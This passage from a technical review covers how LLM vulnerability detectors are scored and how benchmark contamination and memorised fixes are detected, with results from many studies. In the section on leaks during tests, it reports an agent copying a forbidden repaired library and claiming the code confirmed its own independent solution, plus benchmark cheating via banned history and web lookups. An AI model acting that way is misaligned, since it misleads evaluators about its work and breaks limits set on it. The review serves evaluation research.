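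Without context, most models were 50% to 55% accurate, close to guessing. In the strictest setting with context, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy and got 37% of the pairs right. The models called both versions vulnerable in only about 10% of the pairs. DeepSeek-R1's errors were therefore mostly missed bugs, which occurred in roughly half of all pairs.

Li and colleagues changed the scoring as well as the context. GPT-4o judged each model's explanation against the CVE description and the fix. As in Lu and colleagues' scoring, a right verdict with the wrong reason counted as a missed bug. Calling the fixed version vulnerable because of an unrelated problem did not count as a false alarm. In the strict setting, the researchers told the model to ignore the unrelated problem and asked again, up to four times. A model that called both versions vulnerable for an unrelated reason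 could therefore move from the second row of the table of outcomes to the third without any context.

The prompt also named the true type of weakness and marked the lines connected with it, which is help that no one searching for an unknown bug would have. DeepSeek-R1's 37% is therefore a score for judging a suspected weakness, which is easier than finding one unaided.

Some of CORRECT's findings weaken Huang and colleagues' case. TrapEval gave its models single functions, so some of their false alarms on fixes may have been reasonable given only that code. Li and colleagues also found that larger models did clearly better once they had context. Huang and colleagues expected larger models to have much the same problem, but tested none above 8 billion parameters.

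Li and colleagues also read the explanations in 37 cases where DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a model without built-in step-by-step reasoning, disagreed about whether a fixed function was vulnerable. V3 overlooked the fix in 6 of its 16 false alarms, and R1 in 2 of its 21. In the other cases, the model discussed the fix but described it as insufficient, which is a different failure from treating the bug and the fix as the same code. The sample is small and excludes fixed functions that both models wrongly flagged.

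CORRECT does not explain TrapEval's main result. The unrelated safe functions also lacked context, yet the same models called only about 20% of them vulnerable, compared with about 90% of the fixes. Missing context might account for part of that gap if fixed functions depend more on outside code, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. CORRECT's models also had no extra training on vulnerability labels, so their results are weak evidence of what such training teaches. Its prompts pointed to the suspicious lines, so the models did not need to guess from the type of code.

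### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

CORRECT's judge, like Lu and colleagues, could compare an explanation with the true cause. In October, *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether an explanation is consistent with the code and with itself, which doesn't require knowing the true cause.

Two security experts read the explanations that four models gave for 64 pairs of functions from SVEN, each pair containing a function with a use-after-free and its fixed version. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 59% or 60% of the functions, and Gemma 4, a smaller open model, on 46%. But the four models correctly identified the use-after-free in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions, and they called both versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of the pairs. These models are much newer than the GPT-4 that Ding and colleagues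 tested, so the problem persisted as models improved, although even newer models now exist.

Free prose is hard to check at scale, so Hu and colleagues had models fill in a structured record with four parts:

1. The relevant variables and what the code does with them, such as setting aside or releasing memory.
2. The steps along each path through the code, with the state of the memory after each step.
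3. A finding for each type of weakness.
4. The final verdict.

For a use-after-free, the record has to show memory being released and then used. In an example from the paper, a model correctly reports a use-after-free, but an outdated comment misleads it into claiming that the function `cache_remove` releases the memory. The release and the error actually occur a few lines later. The mistake is visible because the record names the operation that supposedly released the memory.

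Eight checks then test the record for missing or invented variables, unsupported assumptions, undeclared paths, code that can never run, skipped steps, incorrect state changes, missed cases where two names refer to the same memory, and verdicts that contradict the rest of the record. Ordinary programs do most of the checking, and a language model handles the parts that require interpretation.

To test the checks, Hu and colleagues inserted errors into existing records. The checks on state changes and on the verdict caught all of them. How well the check on assumptions worked depended heavily on which language model ran it, and with two of the three models it usually caught fewer than half of the errors. They therefore left that check and the one on second names out of their main comparison.

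That comparison covered six models and five types of memory and resource errors in C and C++. The table gives the share of records that failed each check. No records failed the check for code that can never run.

| What the check found | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invented variables or operations | 51% | 48% |
| Steps on an undeclared path | 23% | 22% |
| Skipped steps | 31% | 31% |
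| Wrong changes of state | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict inconsistent with the record | 64% | 59% |

Records with correct verdicts had as many errors as records with wrong ones. In one record, Sonnet 5 described a pointer being set to null and used in the next step, then stated that the code had no null-pointer problem. A score based only on verdicts would not reflect this contradiction.

These percentages do not measure how often a model identified the wrong bug. A record can fail because it omits a minor variable or mislabels a path, even if it identifies the true cause. It can also pass every check while describing a different flaw from the recorded one. The percentages are therefore hard to compare with Lu and colleagues' finding that 30.3% of correct verdicts had wrong reasoning.

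Hu and colleagues also looked for evidence that models react to familiar patterns. All six models wrongly called the same 103 safe functions vulnerable, while all six missed only 37 real vulnerabilities. The checks found errors in 98% of the records for those 103 functions, but at least 91% of the records in one of the paper's other comparisons also contained an error, which makes the 98% less striking. Some of the 103 functions may also have real flaws that nobody has recorded.

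In 32.3% of 777 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, the records for the two versions contained exactly the same errors. This is consistent with a model describing code in much the same way whether or not the flaw is there. But the two versions share nearly all their text, so the same errors could also appear because some of that code is hard to describe correctly.

One result supports Li and colleagues' point about context. For bugs in which a program never releases a resource, the models flagged 75% of the vulnerable functions but also 73% of the safe ones. The release may happen in code the models weren't shown, and they tended to answer as if it never happened.

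Hu and colleagues also collected pairs from CVEs that appeared after the models' training, 269 by the paper's breakdown, and found no significant difference in the rate of reasoning errors between these and the older pairs. They conclude that contamination alone does not explain the errors. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so readers cannot tell how large a difference it could have missed. The result also covers only reasoning errors, so memorization could still have helped the models reach correct verdicts on the older bugs.

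### Remembering the fix

Paired scoring exposes a model that remembers only that a function once had a vulnerability, because such a model will call both versions vulnerable. Sonnet 5 did this with a Linux kernel function, citing CVE-2019-6974 for both verdicts. Hu and colleagues judged that CVE to be a different defect from the one in the test. Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge of this kind in 44% of its answers, while the other three models did so in 2% or fewer. A model can also use such knowledge without mentioning it.

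A more exact memory would have the opposite effect. A fix commit marks which lines are old and which are new. A model that had memorised the commit for the PostgreSQL bug could look for the added subtraction, label the version without it vulnerable and the version with it safe, and classify both correctly without working out what the loop does.

A model could give both the right verdict on each version and the right reason from memory, because the reason is public too. CORRECT's judge compared explanations with the CVE description, the commit message and the changed lines, all of which may have been in the models' training data. To find out whether a model relied on memory, researchers need evidence about what was in its training data, or bugs whose fixes cannot have been in it.

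## How answers leak into a test, and how memorisation is detected

A model can get the answer to a vulnerability test from its training data or during the test. Leaks through training are hard to check because most developers keep their training data secret. Leaks during a test mainly affect agents, which are models that can run commands, open files and sometimes browse the web. Agents leave a transcript, so researchers can often see where an answer came from.

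### What training data gives away

Several kinds of public material contain part of an answer:

| Material in the training data | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The project's source code | What the code looks like, in its vulnerable version, its fixed version or both |
| The fix commit | Which lines changed, and which version is the old one |
| The CVE record or advisory | That the flaw exists, its type and the affected product |
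| Blog posts and discussions | The cause, often with an explanation |
| The benchmark's own files | The exact test item and its label |

A fix can end up in training data even if nobody collects the fix commit, because dataset builders usually take a recent copy of each project, which already includes the repairs to old bugs. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) checked six collections of general software bugs against The Stack v2, a public dataset of code for training models. The Stack v2 contained 62% to 79% of the fixes, depending on the collection. The fixed code appears there as ordinary code, with nothing marking it as a repair. A model trained on this data might still call the fixed version of a pair safe simply because that version is familiar.

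Keeping a benchmark private prevents only the kind of leak in the last row of the table. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that a private test built from public documents is contaminated as soon as it exists, and lists cybersecurity among the fields where this is endemic. It also counts a subtler kind of leak, in which the test item is new but follows a pattern common in the training data. A newly written function containing the usual Zip Slip mistake would be an example.

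### Knowing the project, the bug or the fix

A model may recognise a project without knowing about its bugs, or know about a bug without knowing the fix. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested five agents on C and C++ coding tasks based on public projects. Some agents recognised the original project and tried to remember its code, but could still write vulnerable code when the surrounding code was insecure. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the relevant flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, the highest rate of any agent, and three of the others never did.

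A model can also recall a different vulnerability from the one it exploits. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of whether agents can find vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 5 named public CVEs from 2023 in two successful runs on an application called wallabag, but none of them was the flaw it had used.

A model that has seen the documents behind a test item may still not have seen its answer. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can judge if a known vulnerability in a software component affects the project that uses it. Its builders took the items from public pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, but wrote the labels themselves. They audited the pull requests and found that only three discussed whether the vulnerability was exploitable and none contained the label.

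### Leaks during the test

An agent given a project's full version history could look up the fix in a later commit. Test builders can delete those commits, but the fix may also be elsewhere in the agent's workspace.

*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an answer leaking into a test on a leaderboard run by Endor Labs, a software security company. Claude Opus 4.8 had to repair Mako, a Python library. The instructions prohibited searching the version history or the web for a fix, but a repaired copy of Mako was already installed in the project's test environment. The agent opened that copy and wrote that the code confirmed a solution the agent had worked out independently, although the transcript contained no earlier draft. It then reproduced the code character for character, including a comment with an issue number. An agent's account of where its answer came from is therefore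 weak evidence.

Answers can also leak through web access. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites an experiment with hacking contests, in which contestants must find hidden text. Adding web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its answers came from published solutions. Some of the increase may have been legitimate, since an agent can also use the web to read documentation.

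These leaks depend on the particular run, so a benchmark's builders cannot rule them out in advance for every user. Angulo and colleagues recommend cleaning the workspace, cutting off network access and reading the transcripts. They don't count telling the model not to look for the answer as a control, because that works only if the model follows the instruction. In Endor Labs' review, 39 of the 182 confirmed cases of cheating involved the version history or the web, despite a ban on using them.

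### Asking for a bug by its identifier

The simplest test for memorisation is to give a model a CVE identifier and ask for the details. *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT this way between April and June 2024, with 100 real identifiers and 100 invented ones. ChatGPT wrote a believable advisory for 96% of the real identifiers and 97% of the invented ones, so a confident, detailed answer was not evidence of memorisation. An evaluator compared the answers for the real identifiers with the official descriptions and judged 95% totally different.

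ChatGPT could not describe these bugs from their identifiers, but when the researchers gave it the real advisories and asked for the identifiers, it got 94% right. Unless it looked the identifiers up or the advisories contained them, it had learned the connection but could use it in only one direction. A vulnerability test gives the model code, which may help it recall information that an identifier alone does not. Failure to describe a bug from its identifier is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know the bug. A correct description is better evidence of memorisation, as long as it includes details that the model could not have guessed.

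### Completing known code

A completion test gives the model the beginning of a text that may have been in its training data and checks whether the model continues with the original words. The main difficulty is that a model can often guess those words without having memorised them. VEX-Bench tried this test with its pull requests and found a match only because the text repeated the pull request's title, which was already in the prompt.

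Code is especially easy to guess because so much of it is routine. Wu and colleagues therefore designed a completion test around words that are hard to guess:

1. Find code patterns that occur several times in the project, since models memorise repeated text more readily.
2. Choose a word in the pattern that is rare in other projects and difficult to predict from the code before it.
3. Give the model the preceding code, collect many answers, and count a hit if any of them contains the word.
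4. Compare the number of hits with what the model would achieve on a project it has never seen.

The last step is a standard statistical test. If the model has a hit rate of $P_0$ on unseen projects, the probability of getting at least $k$ hits in $n$ attempts by chance is

$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} P_0^{\,i} (1-P_0)^{n-i}.$$

Suppose the usual hit rate is 10% and a model gets 6 hits in 20 attempts, where 2 would be expected. Then $p$ is about 0.011, which is fairly strong evidence that the project was in the training data. The full method gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words. The formula assumes the attempts are independent, which is only roughly true of code from one project.

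This test shows that a model can recall the project, but not whether it can recall the fix. For that, Wu and colleagues examine the project's code instead of questioning the model, checking whether the fix, or equivalent code, was there at the training cutoff. If it was, and the model appears to recall the project, they count the test item as contaminated.

The combined method achieved an AUC of around 0.9 on three open models with known training data. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen contaminated item above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Most of the false alarms in the completion test came from new projects that had copied code from older ones, so the model had seen the code, but in a different project.

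### Detecting exposure without the training data

Other methods use the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of a text, which tend to be higher for text it was trained on. Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities. Wu and colleagues tested four such methods on the same bugs, and most of the AUC values were close to 0.5. In one case, a fix replaced the value `1` with `right`, and the methods gave nearly identical scores to the code before and after the change. Many security fixes are just as small, so it would be hard to tell with these methods which version of a pair a model had seen.

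Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*, describe a competition to find better ways of detecting whether a code file was in a model's training data. Entrants received full access to a model and a set of files labelled by whether they had been in its training data. Their programs then had to classify new files without consulting that data. Entrants developed their programs on two versions of StarCoder2, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the organisers kept a third model, Mellum, for the final evaluation.

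The Poisoned Chalice organisers took the "seen" files from a dataset that both model families had trained on, and the "unseen" files from one that excluded exact and near copies of the training data. A program might still tell the two groups apart by superficial clues, such as the dates, newly released libraries and licence differences mentioned on the Poisoned Chalice website. The organisers therefore trained a simple classifier that looked only at which words a file contained, and kept only the files it got wrong. This made the task harder than it would be with randomly chosen files.

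There were two entries, and the organisers also ran three existing methods:

| Method | AUC on StarCoder2-3B | AUC on Mellum |
|---|---|---|
| SERSEM, the winning entry | 0.773 | 0.753 |
| The other entry and the existing methods | 0.563–0.597 | 0.568–0.613 |

SERSEM gives less weight to predictable syntax and more to the parts of a file that reflect its author's choices, such as comments, long names and text strings. It also examines the model's internal activity. The second entry scored 0.66 in its creators' own tests but 0.591 in the final evaluation on StarCoder2-3B.

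An AUC of 0.77 is useful for estimating how much of a large collection a model has seen, but too low to tell whether it has seen a particular file. Katzy and colleagues explain that a strict threshold for cleaning a benchmark identifies a few files that were almost certainly in the training data but misses most of the rest. Loosening the threshold catches more of them but also discards many files that the model never saw. The competition also tested whole files, whereas a vulnerability and its fix may differ by a single line.

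### The memorisation advantage

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation by measuring how a model's performance falls as its input changes. They assumed that a model relying on memory will fail suddenly once the text differs enough from what it has stored, while a model that understands the code will get worse gradually, if at all.

For tasks that start from code, they replaced more and more variable names with random ones, at five levels of intensity. They asked the model for three answers at each level and averaged the scores. If $s_j$ is the average score at level $j$, the sensitivity to one input is the largest drop between neighbouring levels:

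$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j\,(s_j - s_{j+1}).$$

Two hypothetical models could both fall from 0.9 to 0.5 but differ in sensitivity. If one scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, its sensitivity is 0.1. If the other scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, its sensitivity is 0.4, which Djiré and colleagues would take as a possible sign of memorisation. They are trying to estimate what they call the "memorisation advantage", which is how much better a model does on material it has seen than on similar material it has not.

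Djiré and colleagues tested eight open code models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, including StarCoder, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, on 19 benchmarks, six of them about vulnerabilities. Sensitivity on CVEfixes was below 0.1 for every model, while on the other five (Devign, DiverseVul, ReVeal, VulDetectBench and VulnPatchPairs) it was mostly between 0.4 and 0.8. The low CVEfixes result was a surprise because researchers had long suspected that benchmark of being contaminated. They suggest that the models have learned general vulnerability patterns instead of memorising particular CVEs.

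The result only weakly supports that conclusion. A model that always answers "vulnerable" would have a sensitivity of zero, so low sensitivity is a good sign only if the model was accurate to begin with. General knowledge of vulnerabilities also doesn't obviously explain why models would be stable on CVEfixes but not on DiverseVul, since both consist of functions from public fix commits.

Djiré and colleagues themselves suggest another explanation, that a model may recognise code even after some changes if its training data contains very many copies of it, so that memorisation looks like understanding. Renaming, the only kind of code edit they tried, may be too mild to disrupt such a memory. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, because the model may never have learned enough to handle the altered version. The scores are a reason to investigate a dataset further, but they don't show whether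 it is contaminated.

### Memory in different words

Most tests for memorisation compare text, so they miss a model that reproduces a program's logic in different code. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compared what the code does instead. They gave a model the first line of a function from its training data, plus some of the code before it, and had it write the rest. An AI agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs. If at least 80% of the results matched, the researchers counted the two functions as equivalent.

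A capable model might write an equivalent function without having seen the original. To allow for this, Meeus and colleagues gave the same task to a reference model, usually an earlier version of the tested model that had not been trained on the data in question. They counted a function as memorised only if the tested model reproduced its behaviour and the reference model did not.

Across four open models and five programming languages, this happened for 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions. Comparing the text would have missed more than 90% of these cases. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 memorised 20% to 70% more functions than the 7-billion-parameter version, so the rates may be higher in today's much larger models. The percentages are not estimates for code in general, because the researchers selected functions with distinctive logic and the reference models had already seen some of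 the same code.

The method is limited for vulnerability tests because vulnerable code and its fix usually behave identically on ordinary inputs. The two versions could easily agree on 80% of the results, so the method could show that a model remembers what `process` does in zt-zip, but probably not whether it remembers the version with the path check.

### Recognising a remembered fix

An agent's transcript gives researchers more to examine than a one-word verdict. If it contains a CVE identifier that nobody gave the agent, the agent may be recalling the vulnerability from memory. MobileCybench's audit covered 124 runs in which an agent had triggered a vulnerability. Ten of these had no transcript, so the audit's counts are minimums. In six runs, the agent named the exact identifier of a CVE or a GitHub advisory, but in three of those it had looked up public material during the test. In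 another run, the agent looked up an advisory without naming any identifier. Auditors therefore have to check an agent's web requests as well as what it writes.

Language models can do some of this checking. In an example from *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both flagged a specific value that an agent had used but that appeared in neither the instructions nor any tool's output. The agent must have remembered or guessed such a value, and the harder it is to guess, the more likely it was remembered.

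Endor Labs looked for similar signs in the code that agents wrote, and attributed 137 of its 182 confirmed cases of cheating to memory of the original fix. Compagna mentions copied comments hundreds of characters long, unusual phrasing, occasional typos and CVE identifiers that were not in the task. In one case, an agent working on part of the Plone content management system reproduced the original developers' comments about which file types a browser may display.

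After the review, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved securely in the Claude Code agent fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. The company also changed how it scored its security tests, so memory and other leaks may not account for the whole drop. This is a vendor's report about its own leaderboard, and it gives no error rate for the review. The copied comments are hard to explain except by memory, but readers cannot tell how many of the 137 cases were as clear.

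An academic study, *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), found similar behaviour when it gave three models 300 known C and C++ vulnerabilities to repair. It measured how closely each repair matched the developer's in wording, structure and data flow, ignoring comments and the contents of text strings. Any repair scoring above 0.75 out of 1 counted as memorised.

| Model | Close matches, model alone | Close matches, as an agent |
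|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

A model working alone saw only the vulnerable code and a little of the code around it, while a model working as an agent could explore the whole project and test its repair. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps models retrieve fixes they have memorised. But the context would also help a model with no memory of the fix to find the right place and the right condition. Such a model might then write the same fix as the original, since there may be only one natural way to write a missing length check.

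Wu and colleagues had rejected this kind of comparison for that reason. They add that it can also miss memorisation, when a model has memorised the idea of a fix but writes it differently. The 25% average in *PatchBench* is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often agents relied on memory. A copied typo is stronger evidence of memorisation than a copied condition, because nothing in the task would lead an agent to write the typo.

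### Whether exposure raised the score

Exposure to a test item affects a model's result only if the model would have done worse without it. The model may have been able to find the bug anyway, or may have retained nothing useful from the item.

Some evidence suggests that the effect can be large. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that StarCoder-7B's success rate on 108 benchmark problems that were in its training data was 4.9 times its rate on the rest. However, those 108 problems may also have been easier, and some of the others may have leaked undetected.

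An experiment in which researchers control a model's exposure to the test data is more convincing. Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments on vulnerability classification in *BenchGuard*. Their framework gives less weight to training records that are near-duplicates, boilerplate or too similar to the test. It also applies statistical tests to a model's answers to flag results that genuine reasoning would be unlikely to produce. Across five experiments, overlap between training and test data raised scores, but the gain disappeared on records that did not overlap. If training on the overlapping records had made the models better at the task in general, some of the gain should have remained. By deliberately adding leaked material, the researchers also separated two mechanisms behind the inflated scores.

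Leaked vulnerability records can inflate a score, but the size of the effect will differ between models. Wu and colleagues removed contaminated items from two popular tests of general bug fixing. On tasks of medium difficulty, the success rates of the ten best entries fell by more than 20% of their original values. The fall was 40% for systems from 2023 and 5% for those from 2025, which suggests that newer models depended less on having seen the fixes. The remaining items may also have been harder, since many counted as clean only because developers had later removed or rewritten the fix.

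Finding no sign of exposure is even weaker evidence, because developers often train a model further after it has learned from a large body of text, and this can hide the traces. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, concealed evidence that the model had seen test items earlier in training. Existing detection methods also found hardly any trace when researchers trained advanced reasoning models on test questions with worked solutions.

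Angulo and colleagues propose a reporting form that allows "unknown" as an answer about contamination, which is often the accurate answer when a model's training data is secret. Few publications report even that much. Of the 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports they examined, only 5% fully described what had been done to keep test items out of the training data, and none covered every kind of leak. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing bugs that became public after the training cutoff, or code that was never public.

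## Old against new bugs, and public against private code

Researchers estimate how much of a model's score comes from memory by comparing its results on older public bugs with its results on bugs disclosed after its training cutoff or found in unpublished code.

The trouble is that the two groups contain different bugs. A lower score on the unseen group may mean that the model had memorised the other one. But the unseen bugs may also be harder, belong to other types of weakness or come from other kinds of project. There are usually few of them as well, so chance alone can produce a large gap. Suppose a model's true success rate is $p$ in both groups, and the groups contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ bugs. Its two scores will then differ by more than

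$$1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

only about one time in twenty. For a model that finds three quarters of the bugs, this comes to 22 percentage points with groups of 81 and 19, and 17 points with groups of 100 and 35. Those are the group sizes that Dozono and colleagues had for their date comparison and their public–private comparison.

### Which date counts

Splitting bugs into old and new requires a knowledge cutoff for the model and a date for each bug, and both are imprecise. PELCRA's *LLMLagBench* estimates models' cutoffs from their answers to more than 1,700 questions spanning 2021 to 2025. The estimates often differ from the developers' stated dates by months or years. Many models have several partial cutoffs, because different phases of training add knowledge from different periods.

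A bug has at least three dates: when somebody wrote the faulty code, when the fix became public, and when the CVE record appeared. Most date splits use the CVE date, but Dozono and colleagues point out that the fix and the details are usually public before then. For example, the CVE record for the Zip Slip bug in zt-zip appeared seven weeks after Snyk made the problem public. If a model's training cutoff fell between those two dates, a split by CVE date would count the bug as unseen, even though the problem was public before the cutoff.

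The faulty code is older still, so a model may have learned it well in training without learning that it is faulty. This could lower the score on new bugs. A model that tends to call familiar code safe would do better when its training data contains the repaired version, and worse when the data contains only the vulnerable one. Dozono and colleagues suggest that scores on newer code could instead be higher. Programmers have written much of the code since 2023 with AI assistants, so it may resemble the models' training data.

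One improvement is to split the bugs separately for each model. Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, do this for a Java dataset of 30,637 methods and 1,740 CVEs. For each model they label a test item "risky" if its CVE came out before the model's cutoff and "clean" if it came out later, and they ask users to report the F1 score on the clean items next to the score on all items. The table covers the four models they call the strongest, on test bugs from July 2023 onwards:

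| Model | Cutoff used | Risky share of test items | F1, all items | F1, clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 12% | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 32% | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 44% | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 59% | 0.444 | 0.480 |

The cutoffs of GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 are one month apart, and 1,419 of the 12,139 test items are clean under the earlier cutoff but risky under the later one. An error of a few weeks in a stated cutoff can therefore put many items in the wrong group.

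If memory had raised the scores, they should be lower on the clean items, but three of the four are higher. (The paper's text says that all four rose, but its table shows no rise for DeepSeek-V3.) Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the risky items are harder. That may be right, but the F1 figures come from a sample of only 200 items. If the sample matches the dataset's make-up, it contains about 34 vulnerable methods, of which perhaps 14 are clean for Claude Sonnet 4. A difference of 0.036 then depends on a handful of answers. F1 also rises with the share of vulnerable items, which may differ between the clean items and the rest.

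### Very few new bugs

Dozono and colleagues split their 100 public Java bugs at the start of 2023, which gave 81 older and 19 newer ones. All five models had a lower F1 score on the newer bugs, by 5 to 26 points. The table shows recall, where each newer bug is worth more than five points:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Recall, before 2023 | Recall, 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 80% | 58% |
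| o3-mini | October 2023 | 73% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 42% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 78% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 75% | 68% |

Only three of the fifteen differences in precision, recall and F1 were statistically significant: recall for GPT-4o, and recall and F1 for o3-mini. Dozono and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

The two models with the earliest cutoffs fell furthest, as one would expect if exposure mattered. But 18 of the 19 newer CVEs date from 2023, so they came out before either Claude model's cutoff, and most of them probably before October 2023 too. The split is therefore closer to a comparison of bugs that had been public for years with bugs that had been public for months than of seen bugs with unseen ones. The older bugs had more time to collect write-ups, so memory could still explain the drop, but comparing CVE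 dates with cutoffs can't confirm it.

The earlier paper *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad, 2025) compared 593 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2019 with a small set from 2025. With the best of four prompts, ten models recognised an average of 57.9% of the older vulnerable samples and 67.5% of the newer ones. The paper takes the higher score on newer samples as evidence that models reason instead of remembering, but such a small set can easily mislead.

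However, average accuracy on the fixed versions fell from 57.7% to 51.0%. The mean of the accuracies on vulnerable and fixed versions hardly moved, from 57.8% to 59.3%. The models mostly just answered "vulnerable" more often on the newer set, which doesn't show that they understood the code better. Every model's score on the 2025 set is a multiple of five, which suggests that the set has about 20 bugs, so a gain of ten points would be about two bugs.

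### A date split with scores near chance

Zibaeirad and Vieira later built a larger and cleaner date split, CWE-Trace, from the hand-checked Linux kernel bugs described earlier. It has one vulnerable–patched pair for each of 417 CVEs, 314 from 2024 or earlier and 103 from 2025. They gave each version of the code to eight models and asked whether it was vulnerable, first without a hint and then with the suspected type of weakness named. The models could decline to answer, but this counted as an error.

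To see whether a model leans towards one answer, they subtract its accuracy on safe code from its accuracy on vulnerable code:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} - \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

A rule that always answers "vulnerable" has a bias of +100 points, and one that always answers "safe" has −100. Both have an accuracy of 50% on complete pairs. The table averages the questions with and without a hint:

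| Model | Accuracy, up to 2024 | Accuracy, 2025 | Bias, up to 2024 | Bias, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 50.0% | 49.8% | +94.8 | +90.8 |
| CodeLlama | 50.2% | 53.9% | +67.8 | +55.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51.3% | 50.5% | +43.0 | +27.2 |
| Mistral | 48.2% | 49.8% | +11.9 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.3% | 9.5% | −26.9 | −14.1 |
| StarCoder2 | 40.8% | 41.3% | −33.1 | −41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.7% | 51.5% | −41.4 | −53.4 |
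| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 51.5% | −85.5 | −89.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini had almost the same accuracy, although one labelled nearly everything vulnerable and the other nearly everything safe. Qwen3-4B scored far below 50% because it usually declined to answer. The static analyser Semgrep also scored near chance.

The bias figure can be as misleading as accuracy when it is averaged over different questions. Mistral looks nearly balanced at +11.9 because two large, opposite biases roughly cancel. Without a hint, the model correctly classified 88.2% of the older vulnerable samples and 10.5% of the fixed ones, a bias of almost +78. When the prompt named a type of weakness, the figures were 20.1% and 73.9%, a bias of about −54.

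Average accuracy across the eight models was about the same on the older bugs (44.3%) and the newer ones (44.7%). Each model's bias also stayed much the same, which suggests that most of its answers depended on its general tendencies rather than on knowledge of particular bugs.

This is only weak evidence that contamination does not inflate scores in general. Memory can raise a score only if the model uses it, and a model that scores 50% on the older bugs shows no sign of help from memory or anything else. The result does show that exposure alone is not enough to raise scores. The Linux kernel and its fixes have been public for decades, and most of these models had probably read much of both, yet they could not tell the bugs from the repairs.

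The models were also mostly small or old. Those with a published size have 4 to 30 billion parameters, and their cutoffs run from about September 2022 to early 2025. The prompts contained no examples and no instruction to reason step by step. A much stronger model might have memorized more and might make better use of it. The split between old and new bugs is also uncertain for Qwen3-4B. Zibaeirad and Vieira had to infer its cutoff of "late 2024–early 2025" partly from its release date, and that range may overlap with the first of the 2025 bugs.

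The older bugs also cover more types of weakness than the newer ones, 74 against 19. When Zibaeirad and Vieira asked GPT-4.1-mini for a ranked list of possible types, its ranking score rose from 5.8% on the older bugs, which it might have seen before, to 27.6% on the newer ones, which it had not. (The score is 100% if the right type always comes first, and it falls as the right type appears further down the list.) Zibaeirad and Vieira attribute much of the rise to the newer bugs covering fewer types.

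The paper's abstract and body give different figures for identifying the exact type, so anyone quoting the paper should check which one they are using. The abstract says that exact identification stayed below 1.3%, but in the body, the best unmodified model, again GPT-4.1-mini, ranked the right type first for 14.71% of the 2025 bugs.

### Overlap with the data used for extra training

CWE-Trace also contains a second test of contamination, which is easy to confuse with the first. This one involves fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller dataset after a model's pretraining on a very large body of text. Zibaeirad and Vieira fine-tuned three models on each of five vulnerability datasets, including PrimeVul and Devign. About 60% of the older CVEs in CWE-Trace also appear in at least one of those datasets.

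Fine-tuning did not consistently help more on the CVEs that were in the training dataset than on the others. After training on LineVul, Qwen3-4B gained 33.2 points on the overlapping CVEs and 36.0 points on the rest. Most of that gain came from the model answering at all, since it had declined so often before. DeepSeek-R1 got worse on both groups. Llama 3.1 was nearly unchanged on the overlapping CVEs and worse on the rest, which is compatible with a small benefit from the overlap. The paper's abstract reports the overall result as "data contamination provides no measurable advantage".

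That wording is too broad. The CVEs outside a fine-tuning dataset were just as public as those inside it, so either kind could have been in the model's pretraining data. Comparing the two groups can show what fine-tuning added, but only the date split provides evidence about what the model learned in pretraining.

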